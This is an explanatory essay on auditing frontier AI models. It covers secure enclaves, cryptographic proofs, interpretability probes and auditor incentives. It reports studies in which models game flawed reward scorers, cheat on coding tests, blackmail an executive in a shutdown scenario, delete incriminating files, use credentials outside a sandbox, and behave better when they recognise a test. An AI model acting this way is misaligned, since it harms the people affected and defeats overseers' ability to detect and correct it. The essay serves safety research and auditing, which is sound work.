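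*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes an experiment in which Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, obtained activations from a model running in an enclave. The model, GLM-5.1, is open, has about 744 billion parameters and ran on eight graphics processors. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, the company whose enclave service Pour Demain used.

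McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave adds 33–38% to running time, but this figure leaves out a larger slowdown from copying activations. Normally, the computer records the hundreds of instructions that produce one token and replays them with a single command. The tool that copies activations cannot work during a replay, so the computer has to issue the instructions one by one. In the set-up for which they give times, a run took 0.445 seconds with the replay shortcut and no enclave. Copying activations raised this to 1.567 seconds, and doing so inside an enclave raised it to 2.168, almost five times as long as normal use. That is acceptable for an audit of a few thousand transcripts, and the slowdown might shrink if the tool switched off the shortcut only for the layers it records.

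Enclaves require each party to trust the hardware instead of the other party, and hardware has flaws. Attackers have extracted secrets from earlier enclaves through side channels, such as small differences in timing. Trask and colleagues warn that a large cluster has more side channels, because the pattern of messages between processors could reveal how the model works. In their pilot, the outside researcher could also see the model's architecture. The engineering is also expensive. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* lists a recommended grant of $10,943,400 over two years for OpenMined's work on frontier models.

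#### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private inputs. It requires no trusted auditor and no special chip. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a system called ZkAudit that works as follows:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to each training example. A commitment is a short string, such as a hash, that hides the example but ties the developer to it.
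2. A public source of random numbers fixes the order in which training uses the examples.
3. The developer trains the model and produces proofs that each change to the weights follows from the data and the previous weights.
4. The developer publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. An auditor sends a test F. The developer computes F(data, weights) and publishes the answer with a proof that it used the committed data and weights.

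Anyone can check the proofs later. The auditor learns the test's result and the model's architecture, but nothing else about the data or weights. The developer has to know the test, F, to run it, so the auditor cannot keep it secret from the developer.

Checking a proof takes about 10 milliseconds. Producing one is slow, because the system has to express every operation as equations between whole numbers. To prove that b is a divided by c, rounded to the nearest whole number, the developer must show that

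2a + c = 2c·b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c.

For a = 7 and c = 2, this gives 16 = 4b + r, so b = 4 and r = 0. Training involves enormous numbers of such calculations. For an image classifier with a few million weights, proving one training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on the precision.

On models that small, audits can be cheap. To check whether a film recommender was suppressing an item, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated the item's rank from a random sample. For a margin of error ε and an error probability δ, the sample size they needed was

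n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

At 90% confidence (δ = 0.1), a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires 600 samples and a proof that costs $0.42, while a margin of 1 point requires 14,979 samples and a proof that costs $10.59. A check for copyrighted pictures in a training set of 1,020 flower photographs cost $108, and an audit that required training the recommender twice cost $8,456.

These cryptographic proofs do not yet work for frontier language models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls them computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes proofs of training as being at an early prototype stage. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge audits for occasional checks when the parties will trust only cryptography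 and want evidence they can recheck, and enclaves when they are willing to trust hardware. Enclaves are therefore the practical choice for frontier models for now. Developers can still publish the commitments without the proofs, since the commitments require almost no computation.

### Is it the right model?

Security rules protect the developer from the auditor, but the auditor also risks being misled by the developer. The company could present a safer model than the one it sells, or remove awkward records before the auditor arrives. It could also present the wrong model by accident, for example if an engineer loads last week's checkpoint.

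The first protection is to fix the model's identity before testing starts. The company gives the auditor a hash of the weights, and the weights used in each test run have to match it. In an enclave, attestation can confirm this automatically. Elsewhere, an auditor on site can choose a server at random and compute the hash from the weights loaded there. At 1 GB a second, hashing 1 TB of weights takes about 17 minutes. To check that the product runs the audited model, the auditor has to repeat this check on production servers, at a time the company does not choose.

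An auditor who cannot reach those servers can send unannounced queries through ordinary customer accounts and compare the answers with the audited model's. Suppose the company sends 5% of its traffic to a different model, and half of that model's answers are recognisably different. Each query then has a 2.5% chance of exposing the switch, and 120 queries give a chance of

1 − 0.975¹²⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The accounts must look ordinary, or the company could send their queries to the audited model. The auditor also needs to know how often that model gives different answers to the same prompt, since a large model can do this even when the software always picks the most likely token. A secret change to the system prompt would look much like a different model, so the auditor should ask the company to explain a mismatch before accusing it of switching models.

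Logs make it harder to hide inconvenient results. For each run, the log should record the time, the hashes of the model, code and inputs, and the hash of the previous entry. If someone later deletes a run, the hash stored in the next entry will no longer match the entry before it. The company and the auditor should each keep a copy, because a company with the only copy could recompute the hashes to hide the deletion. In the 2024 pilot, Trask and colleagues gave each party access to a similar shared log.

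Auditors need a different check for data that the company may have filtered. Before the auditor says which records to examine, the company hands over a list with a hash for every file. The auditor then picks files at random, and the company has to produce files that match the hashes. This prevents the company from replacing files after they are picked, but not from leaving files off the list. To look for missing records, the auditor can compare the list's totals with the training logs, or ask for records that must exist, such as the record of a failure that a customer has already reported publicly.

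If the company returns activations through an interface, the auditor can repeat a random sample of the runs on site and check whether the activations match. Goyal and colleagues' probes detected answers computed from the wrong input, but only in small classifiers. Repeating the runs is therefore the safer test for a language model.

### Trade secrets and personal data

Deeper access exposes how a company selected its data and trained the model, as well as the weights. A competitor may find that information more useful than one finished version of the model. Hurel and colleagues cite the US charges against a former Google employee over trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputing systems. That case concerned an insider, and companies already accept some of this risk from their own staff.

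Attackers could also get in with credentials stolen from an auditor, just as they have used credentials stolen from other outside companies. In August 2025 Google reported that attackers had stolen access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that businesses had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used them to copy large volumes of customer data.

Hurel and colleagues pair each risk with technical, procedural and contractual protections. These are some of the first two kinds:

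| Risk | Technical protection | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Enclaves, environments that block exports | Screening auditors, reviewing logs of their sessions |
| Learning how to rebuild it | Access only to the functions the test requires | Reviewing patterns of queries |
| Accidental exposure | Tools that detect sensitive data leaving the system | Security training, a plan for unexpected discoveries |
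| Stolen login details | Hardware security keys | Monitoring for unusual activity |
| Accounts left open | Automatic expiry | A checklist for ending access |

They make the developer responsible for the technical measures and have the developer and auditor share responsibility for most of the other measures. Charnock and colleagues add encrypted file transfers, records of which files each person opened, and separation of duties, so that no single person controls the whole process.

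These protections can conflict with the audit. A company that reviews every query to catch theft also learns what the auditor is looking for, and could train a model to evade the auditor's probes. One compromise is to give the logs to a security team that has no contact with the people training the model. An enclave reveals less to the company, which can approve the code without seeing the test questions.

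Both the company and the auditor need to protect personal data. Conversations with a coding assistant may contain names, passwords and an employer's private code. Removing the text and keeping only the activations doesn't make the conversations anonymous, because a tool that turns activations into words may recover some of what the user wrote. It is safer to run the auditor's classifier on the company's servers and export only counts.

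Even a count can expose someone if it is small or if the auditor can compare two nearly identical groups. Hurel and colleagues suggest using differential privacy for data access, which adds random noise so that one person's record hardly affects the result. If each person changes a count by at most one, the software can add noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 0.5, the scale is 2 and the noise is within about 6 of zero in 95% of cases. That makes little difference to a count of 1,240 harmful requests, but it hides whether a particular person sent one of them. The same noise would make a count of three useless, and the auditor would then have to read those conversations under supervision, with the names removed.

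### Combining the arrangements

A single audit will often need several of these arrangements. For the coding assistant, the auditor could test dangerous hacking skills on a separate copy of the model on the company's servers, so that transcripts of successful attacks can stay there. To find out whether the model knowingly misreports its test results, the auditor could run a probe on one late layer inside an enclave, keep the labelled examples secret and export one score per reply.

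The claim about what training rewarded is best checked on site, because the auditor may have to follow changes in the scoring code and question the people who made them. For the claim about safeguards in everyday use, the company's servers can count suspicious requests across all traffic, and the auditor can read a small random sample on site.

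## Carrying out the examination and judging the result

A large model computes millions of numbers for every reply, so an auditor with access to its activations will almost always find some pattern that looks suspicious. To tell a real finding from a coincidence, the auditor has to decide beforehand what would count as evidence, and test the tools on models with known faults.

Anthropic's published examinations of its own Claude models illustrate most of the steps. Anthropic reported the results itself and chose the prompts, layers and examples.

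### Writing the plan first

Take the claim that the coding assistant never knowingly misreports a test run. Before opening the model, the auditor writes down the version, the tasks, the layer, the probe's threshold and the results that would decide the question. An invented plan might contain these rules:

- The claim fails if the probe flags at least 20% of the false reports but at most 1% of honest replies, and if suppressing the probe's direction makes the assistant admit skipped tests more often than suppressing any of 20 random directions does.
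- The claim passes if the probe flags at most 1% of the false reports, provided that it caught at least 80% of the lies in models trained to tell them.
- Any other result leaves the claim undecided.

If the probe's direction were no different from a random one, it would have the largest effect of the 21 only one time in 21, or about 5%. The plan should also fix how many directions the auditor will try. In 14 independent tests that each have a 5% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one is

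1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, published in September 2025, describes an experiment with 14 directions. The researchers adjusted the strength of their changes as they went, looking for the largest visible effect that left the output coherent. This is sensible for exploration, but an auditor who has to reach a verdict should choose the strength on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another.

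If limits aren't set in advance, a developer can decide after the tests that every result is acceptable. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about the biological tests in Anthropic's newest system card. He agreed that the model did not belong in the higher risk category but wanted to know what score would have put it there.

### Testing the tools on known cases

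The next step is to find out what the tools detect in models with planted faults, and how often they raise an alarm about clean ones. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this for a new tool at Anthropic called the Jacobian lens. The lens turns an activation into a list of words that the model is inclined to say, now or later. For each layer ℓ, it uses a table of numbers

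J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

The derivative measures how a small change to the activation h at layer ℓ and position t shifts the last layer's activation at the same position or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over 1,000 prompts, so that the result reflects the model's general habits instead of a single conversation. They then computed

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)),

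where norm rescales the vector and W_U is the model's own table for turning its last activation into a score for every token. After the initial averaging, a reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer.

One test used the model from Anthropic's hidden-objective game, whose objective is to get high scores from flawed scoring systems, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. The lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's replies included "reward" and "bias", even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word ever appeared there in a clean version of the model. The logit lens, an older tool without the correction J_ℓ, found neither word in the faulty model.

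Another test compared a clean model with three training stages of a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" were common in all three stages and almost absent from the clean model. They were already common after the model trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. The words may therefore partly reflect what the model had read, so an auditor could not take them as proof of what it would do.

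These tests were also easier than an audit, because the researchers knew the faults and could count words that matched them. An auditor has to decide which words on a long list matter. In a fairer calibration, a colleague would mix faulty and clean models and not tell the auditor which are which. The clean ones should include a model that often discusses deception for innocent reasons, such as one trained on crime novels.

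### Behaviour first, then activations

The auditor then runs behavioural tests, keeping every prompt and reply so that the internal examination can use the same inputs. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used 100 artificial scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, such as deleting evidence of the model's own misconduct. The model never misbehaved, but in over 80% of cases its output mentioned that the situation looked like a test, so its perfect score might not reflect how it behaves outside tests.

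The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early stage of its later training with the finished model. Features they labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text" were among the ten that had grown most on these scenarios. They measured the features only while the model read the prompt, because the features might otherwise have responded to the model's own remarks about being in a test. On ordinary documents, used as a control, features hardly changed.

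A second comparison needed only the logits from two versions of the model. The researchers chose each token from exaggerated scores,

z_amplified = z_new + α(z_new − z_old),

where α = 0 gives the new model and α = 1 doubles its difference from the old one. The exaggerated model mentioned tests more often and earlier, including in a scenario where the real one had not mentioned them at all. An auditor with grey-box access to two versions could do the same.

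Gurnee and colleagues applied their lens to Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where an AI assistant reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, "leverage" at the emails about the affair, and "survival" at the news of the shutdown. These readings came before the model had written anything, but they did not establish that the representations influenced what it did next.

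### Changing the suspected cause

To find out, the researchers suppressed the representations and ran the tests again. The table shows how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved.

| Test | Unaltered | With awareness of the test suppressed | For comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction | 0% with random features suppressed; about 11% for the older Sonnet 4 | Anthropic |
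| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 0% | A few per cent at most | Over 40% for Sonnet 4 | Anthropic |
| Financial crimes | 0% | 0% | – | Anthropic |
| Blackmail, six prompts with 30 runs each | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 | – | Gurnee and colleagues |

The first result depends on the comparison with random features, because any strong enough disturbance might make a model behave badly. Suppressing ten random features with equal strength produced no misconduct. In the blackmail experiment, Gurnee and colleagues compared the altered model with the unaltered one, and an auditor who repeats it should add random directions. The 180 runs contain less information than 180 different scenarios would, because runs of the same prompt tend to resemble each other.

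In the blackmail scenario, the change reduced the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test from 71% to 3%. Even then, the model usually refused and argued that blackmail is wrong, so its good behaviour depended only partly on recognising the test. The 7% blackmail rate comes from an altered model in an invented situation, so it does not estimate how often the model would blackmail anyone in real use.

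Anthropic offers several explanations for its results. A suppressed direction may contain something about ethics as well as tests, although the researchers thought this unlikely from the examples that activated it. In one case the altered model deleted incriminating files without the reasoning that usually precedes such an act, so the change may have damaged its ability to reason. The effect also need not involve strategic deception, since recognising a test could simply remind the model of its principles.

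The researchers also repeated the experiment on a version of the model from earlier in training. Misconduct rose more in that version than in the finished model, in some cases above the rate for Sonnet 4. This suggests that later training improved the model's conduct in ways that do not depend on recognising tests.

### What later system cards add

Later cards give more reason not to rely on what a model says about being tested. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that this model mentioned tests less often than its predecessor, although other analysis suggested that it could often recognise them without saying so. Anthropic's probes and other tools also found far more awareness of being tested in Mythos Preview than its written reasoning showed. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that one measure of that model's stated awareness of being tested was higher than for recent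 models, while Anthropic's automated testing tool, Petri, showed it was lower. Anthropic seemed confident that Petri was wrong.

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Three days later, the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) described how the system card measures the model's awareness of being tested. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the interpretability readings connect awareness of the test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

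In cheema's view, the card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. That makes an otherwise very good result hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports more than 1,800 tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that the model was not supposed to leave. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tests, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. The model may have become much safer, or it may have recognised more of the tests. Anthropic says that the increased suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. Repeating the tests with awareness suppressed, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4.5, would help separate the two explanations.

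### Having a second team repeat the key results

A second team should first rerun the decisive experiments on the same inputs, to catch errors in the code, and then use new inputs, to catch results that depend on the original prompts. To repeat the Sonnet 4.5 experiments, outsiders would need:

- the early and finished versions of the model, and Sonnet 4 for comparison
- the full sets of prompts, beyond the printed examples
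- the trained sparse autoencoder, or enough activations to train another
- permission to read and change activations at every position in the text
- the strength of each change, and the classifiers that marked replies as misaligned or garbled.

The Jacobian lens also requires gradients, which Charnock and colleagues list only at AL3, their deepest level of access. But the developer could compute the tables J_ℓ once and let auditors use them through an interface that returns only words. An auditor who distrusts the tables could recompute one on site.

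Outsiders have begun to try the method on other models. *J-Space*, a Hugging Face article, reproduces a small example on an open model, which helps to show that the method works but cannot confirm what Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache commented on the research after several exchanges with one of its authors, and Anthropic changed the report partly in response to their questions. Their criticism is useful, but confirming the findings would also require a second team to run the experiments.

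Checking one tool against another is a weaker substitute. Gurnee and colleagues compared their lens with a natural-language autoencoder, which turns activations into sentences. Across about 94,000 positions in test transcripts of Opus 4.6, the autoencoder and a judge model found 198 where Opus 4.6 seemed to recognise a test without saying so. A simple score from the lens separated these from a sample of the other positions with an AUROC of 0.853. But both tools read the same activations, so they could share an error.

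When Gurnee and colleagues gave the lens to an automated investigator, most of the answers they counted as correct came from earlier work with the autoencoder. If the two tools disagreed, the lens would lose marks even where the autoencoder was wrong. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a related concern that when most evaluators come from the same family as the model they judge, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. A second team should therefore include people who can read the disputed transcripts themselves.

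### Recording what nobody could check

The last step is to list what the examination did not cover. For the Jacobian lens, the list would begin with concepts that have no single-token name. For example, "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text the model reads, shows up only as two separate words. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the researchers cannot interpret some later ones either. A well-practised behaviour may also bypass the representations that the lens reads.

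The auditor should also list the layers, languages and tools the team left out, the experiments that failed, and the garbled replies it discarded. If a strong change made 30% of the replies unusable, the misconduct rate among the rest could be misleading.

The record also needs an expiry date. Gomez and colleagues judge that assurance about a model's behaviour goes out of date fastest, because models change and people find new ways around safeguards. They judge that assurance about a company's governance lasts longest. An auditor can name the events that void a finding, such as further training or a new tool that gives the model more permissions.

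### How many alerts are right

Suppose an auditor runs a probe over a million transcripts, 100 of which contain deception. The probe detects 95% of deceptive transcripts and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. Those figures sound excellent. The share of alerts that are right is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

where π is the proportion of deceptive transcripts, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate.

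| False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are right | Reading time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 841 hours |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% | 16 hours |

Fewer than one in 100 of the first probe's alerts are correct, because honest transcripts far outnumber deceptive ones. A report that described all 10,094 flagged transcripts as deceptive would be wrong about nearly all of them. The second probe produces few enough alerts for people to read them all in two working days. Each probe still misses five deceptive transcripts.

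To be 95% confident that the probe's false-alarm rate is no higher than 0.01%, the auditor needs to test it on about 30,000 transcripts known to be honest, even if it raises no false alarms. A test on 500 with no false alarms would show only that the rate is below about 0.6%.

A second detector can reduce the number of false alerts. If it also detects 95% of lies and has a 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, about 90 true and 100 false alerts remain. Independence is doubtful if, for example, both detectors respond to fictional stories, because the same innocent transcripts would trigger both.

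The same arithmetic applies when comparing the lens with the autoencoder. A score with an AUROC of 0.853 might detect about 80% of the 198 positions while falsely flagging 25% of the others. It would then raise roughly 23,600 alerts, and fewer than 1% of them would match the autoencoder's findings. Gurnee and colleagues present the score only as a proof of concept, and built it from two words, "fictional" and "simulation".

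### When the search finds nothing

Now suppose that the auditor draws 3,000 transcripts at random and finds no deception. If the detector catches a fraction d of deceptive transcripts, the highest rate p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − dp)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / (3,000 d).

For a perfect detector, d = 1 and p is about 0.1%, so the upper limit is about 1,000 deceptive transcripts in a million. For a detector that catches 60% of them, p is about 0.17% and the limit is about 1,700. The auditor cannot rule out the 100 deceptive transcripts in the earlier example, because a random sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of containing none of them.

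Auditors usually estimate the detection rate, d, from planted lies. If the probe catches 60% of those but only 20% of the model's actual lies, the limit is 0.5%. The auditor should therefore report the limit for several plausible values of d and explain where each value came from.

Finding no evidence of danger is different from having evidence of safety, as Anthropic's assessments in 2026 illustrate. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Incidents can reveal what an examination missed, so an auditor should compare them with earlier findings and lower the tools' estimated detection rate if they should have given a warning but did not.

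### How a reading can mislead

The lens may respond to stories instead of tests, just as a lie probe may have learned topic or length instead of lying. Gurnee and colleagues warn that "fictional" could appear in the lens when a user is discussing novels. An auditor can check for this with a realistic test that contains no story and a genuine conversation about one. If the detector responds to the conversation but not the test, it is detecting stories. A lie probe needs the same kind of check. If the lies in its training set were mostly long, the auditor can try it on short lies and long honest replies.

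Labels on features can mislead even when people write them. The feature in Sonnet 4.5 that grew most during training on the test about financial crimes was one that researchers had labeled "Sexual/NSFW roleplay". Perhaps it responds to role-play in general, or to something else the two kinds of text share. Automatic labels pose the same problem on a larger scale, and Anthropic used them for most features. Before relying on a label, an auditor should write new examples that ought to activate the feature and near misses that ought not to.

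Anthropic also tested whether its four main features could predict behaviour without any intervention. It collected ten replies from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 to each of the 100 tempting scenarios. Among replies that did not mention a test, the features distinguished good from bad conduct better than chance, but only weakly. The features therefore explain some of the difference in conduct, but a monitor that used them alone would miss most of what causes it.

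Performance on familiar lies may not carry over to new ones, as Goyal and colleagues found when they tested their probes on kinds of deception absent from the training data. Auditors can allow for this by leaving one kind of planted deception out of calibration and using it only for the final check. This gives a more realistic value for d, though a frontier model could still deceive in a way that nobody planted.

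### Can interpretability find deception reliably?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the optimistic position in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He hoped for something like a brain scan for AI, with a high chance of revealing a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Part of his case is that outputs alone may neither prove nor rule out deception, because a deceptive model will try to behave well when people are watching.

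Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that examining a model's internals will not reliably reveal deception. Models store many concepts in overlapping directions, so every reading contains some noise. Tools such as sparse autoencoders reproduce the activations imperfectly, and a deceptive computation could be in the part they leave out. It is also very hard to show that something is absent from a system that nobody fully understands. Nanda did not expect black-box methods to be highly reliable either, and wanted interpretability to be one of several layers of defence.

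The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, because a tool could detect most problems and still be unable to certify that a model has none. Researchers at Amodei's company now agree with Nanda on the second point. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues wrote that their results could make the lens highly useful for monitoring, but they declined to claim that monitoring with it is sufficient or that every sophisticated plan must appear in it. Anthropic had recommended in the Sonnet 4.5 card that white-box audits become a standard part of safety testing before release, a recommendation one can accept without believing that such an audit can show that a model has no problems.

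The evidence so far supports Amodei's case for looking inside models better than it supports his timetable. Interventions on Sonnet 4.5 exposed misconduct that ordinary tests had missed, and the lens revealed planted objectives on prompts where the replies looked normal. Nobody has shown similar success in ruling out deception in a frontier model, and planted cases cannot establish the detection rate for faults that arise on their own. An auditor can give weight to a suspicious reading if an intervention confirms it and a second team repeats it. If the reading is clean, the auditor can claim no more than the tool's tested detection rate allows.

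## Choosing auditors and holding them to account

Most readers of an audit report cannot rerun the probes or check the detection rates, so they have to rely on the auditor. They have good reason to do so if the auditor has the necessary skills and is independent of the developer. The auditor should also owe a duty of care to the people who use the report, answer to someone besides the developer, and face a penalty for careless work or leaks.

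An auditor may not owe a duty of care (an obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others) to customers who rely on its report. Suppose a hospital buys the coding assistant because an auditor reported that it never hides failed tests, but the auditor never opened the action logs. The hospital may have no claim against the auditor, whose contract was with the developer. Unless that contract or the law also protects outsiders, an auditor can lose more by leaking a trade secret than by missing a dangerous fault.

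In November 2026 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published the main terms of its upcoming work inside OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists terms on access, payment, staff and disputes, but no penalty for a poor assessment. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce calls the committee independent, but it is part of OpenAI's governance and not a public authority.

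### Four kinds of auditor

The table compares the likely candidates in general terms, and individual organisations differ.

| | Competence | Independence | Answers to | Penalty for negligence or leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Experienced testers, some cleared to handle state secrets | Needs no fees from developers, but ministers may want to protect a national industry | Ministers and parliament | Discipline or prosecution for leaks, little for a poor test |
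| Non-profit evaluator | Specialists, but few of them | Can refuse fees, but needs developers to grant access | Its board and donors | Lost reputation, damages for a leak |
| Commercial firm | Can hire quickly and work at scale | Usually depends on fees, and may sell the developer other services | Clients and shareholders | Damages, lost clients |
| University researchers | Strong on new methods, less used to production systems | Salaries don't depend on the result, though company grants may matter | Their university, funders and peers | Damaged careers, damages for a leak |

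No type of auditor in the table is satisfactory on every point. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't depend on Anthropic for income, but it has done research with the company. A university group may develop the best probe, but the student who built it may then leave. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors who lack some of the expertise form consortia or hire subcontractors. For the coding assistant, a commercial firm could examine the logs while academics check the probe, as long as one body signs the report and takes responsibility for all of it.

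For any kind of auditor, who chooses and pays them determines whether they gain or lose by reporting bad news.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on choosing and paying auditors comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors, often at a price below the cost of taking the measurements. The written safeguards looked strict: the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

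Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants for two years. By random assignment, 233 plants came under the new rules and 240 stayed under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), while plants under the old rules reported paying an average of 24,000.
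- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically ten days later.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated for each pollutant p

Δ_p = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of the repeat readings,

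and averaged the results. A value of zero means that the two sets of readings agree, and a negative value means that the auditor understated the pollution.

Under the old rules the average was −0.30, and auditors falsely reported a plant as within the legal limit in 29% of their readings. Many of these false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than suspiciously low ones.

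The new rules made a false pass 23 percentage points less likely, a fall of about 80%. Auditors' readings were 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher than under the old rules, removing at least half of the understatement. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets of rules, they still found more truthful reporting under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

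The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so we can't tell how much each contributed, though other evidence in the study suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep winning business despite the checks. Without checks, a plant could pay the assigned auditor on the side. And if the fee doesn't cover the measurements, even an honest auditor can't afford to take them.

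### Enron and Arthur Andersen

People who write about auditors' conflicts of interest often cite Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the usual account. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from the company, and ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. The collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions. The usual lesson is that an auditor should not sell other services to the company it audits.

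The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted such services and let the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board decide who may audit public companies, investigate auditors and fine them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the proposal failed. Companies went on paying their own auditors. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

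Enron is weaker evidence than Gujarat. It is a single case that people remember because it went badly, and we cannot tell from it how Andersen would have behaved without the consulting fees.

### Where the comparisons with AI are weak

The Gujarat checks worked because a second team could measure the same chimney with the same equipment. An AI auditor's count of successful cyberattacks is at least as easy to check, since a second team can rerun the same tests on the same weights. But there is no agreed way to measure whether a model knowingly misreports its work, so there is no basis for paying auditors a bonus for accuracy on that question. Regulators could instead include models with planted faults in an auditor's workload and pay for each fault found. This would reward skill at finding planted faults, though not necessarily natural ones.

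The number of audits matters too. If checkers repeat each reading with a probability of 20%, an auditor who falsifies ten readings faces a chance of

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

that at least one gets a second look. An AI auditor may complete only two large audits a year. Picking whole audits at random with the same probability would miss both of them 64% of the time. It would be better to recheck a random part of every audit.

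Gujarat also had a legal limit for each pollutant and a regulator that could close a plant or cut off its electricity. In the first year of the trial, it had 42 audit firms, all certified to do much the same job. Random assignment is far less attractive when only two or three teams have the skills, or when the developer can reject the team it is assigned.

The comparison with Enron has a different weakness. Financial auditors check accounts against detailed standards, and the law requires public companies to have an audit, so an auditor that loses one client can find another. Several AI evaluators take no fees, but they cannot examine a closed model unless its developer gives them access, and banning consulting work would not change that.

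### METR and the price of access

METR, for example, avoids fees but still depends on developers. It takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, though it can use the companies' products without paying for all the computing power. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes METR's own disclosure that this benefit and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on the project covered by the disclosure had close personal relationships with company employees. It has since set up a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs the skills it needs against possible bias.

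Critics doubt that this is enough. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a critic of the whole field, goes further, arguing that evaluation organisations are not independent of AI companies, whatever they claim. METR's disclosures support part of this criticism, since they describe a real incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies, but they do not show that METR has softened a finding.

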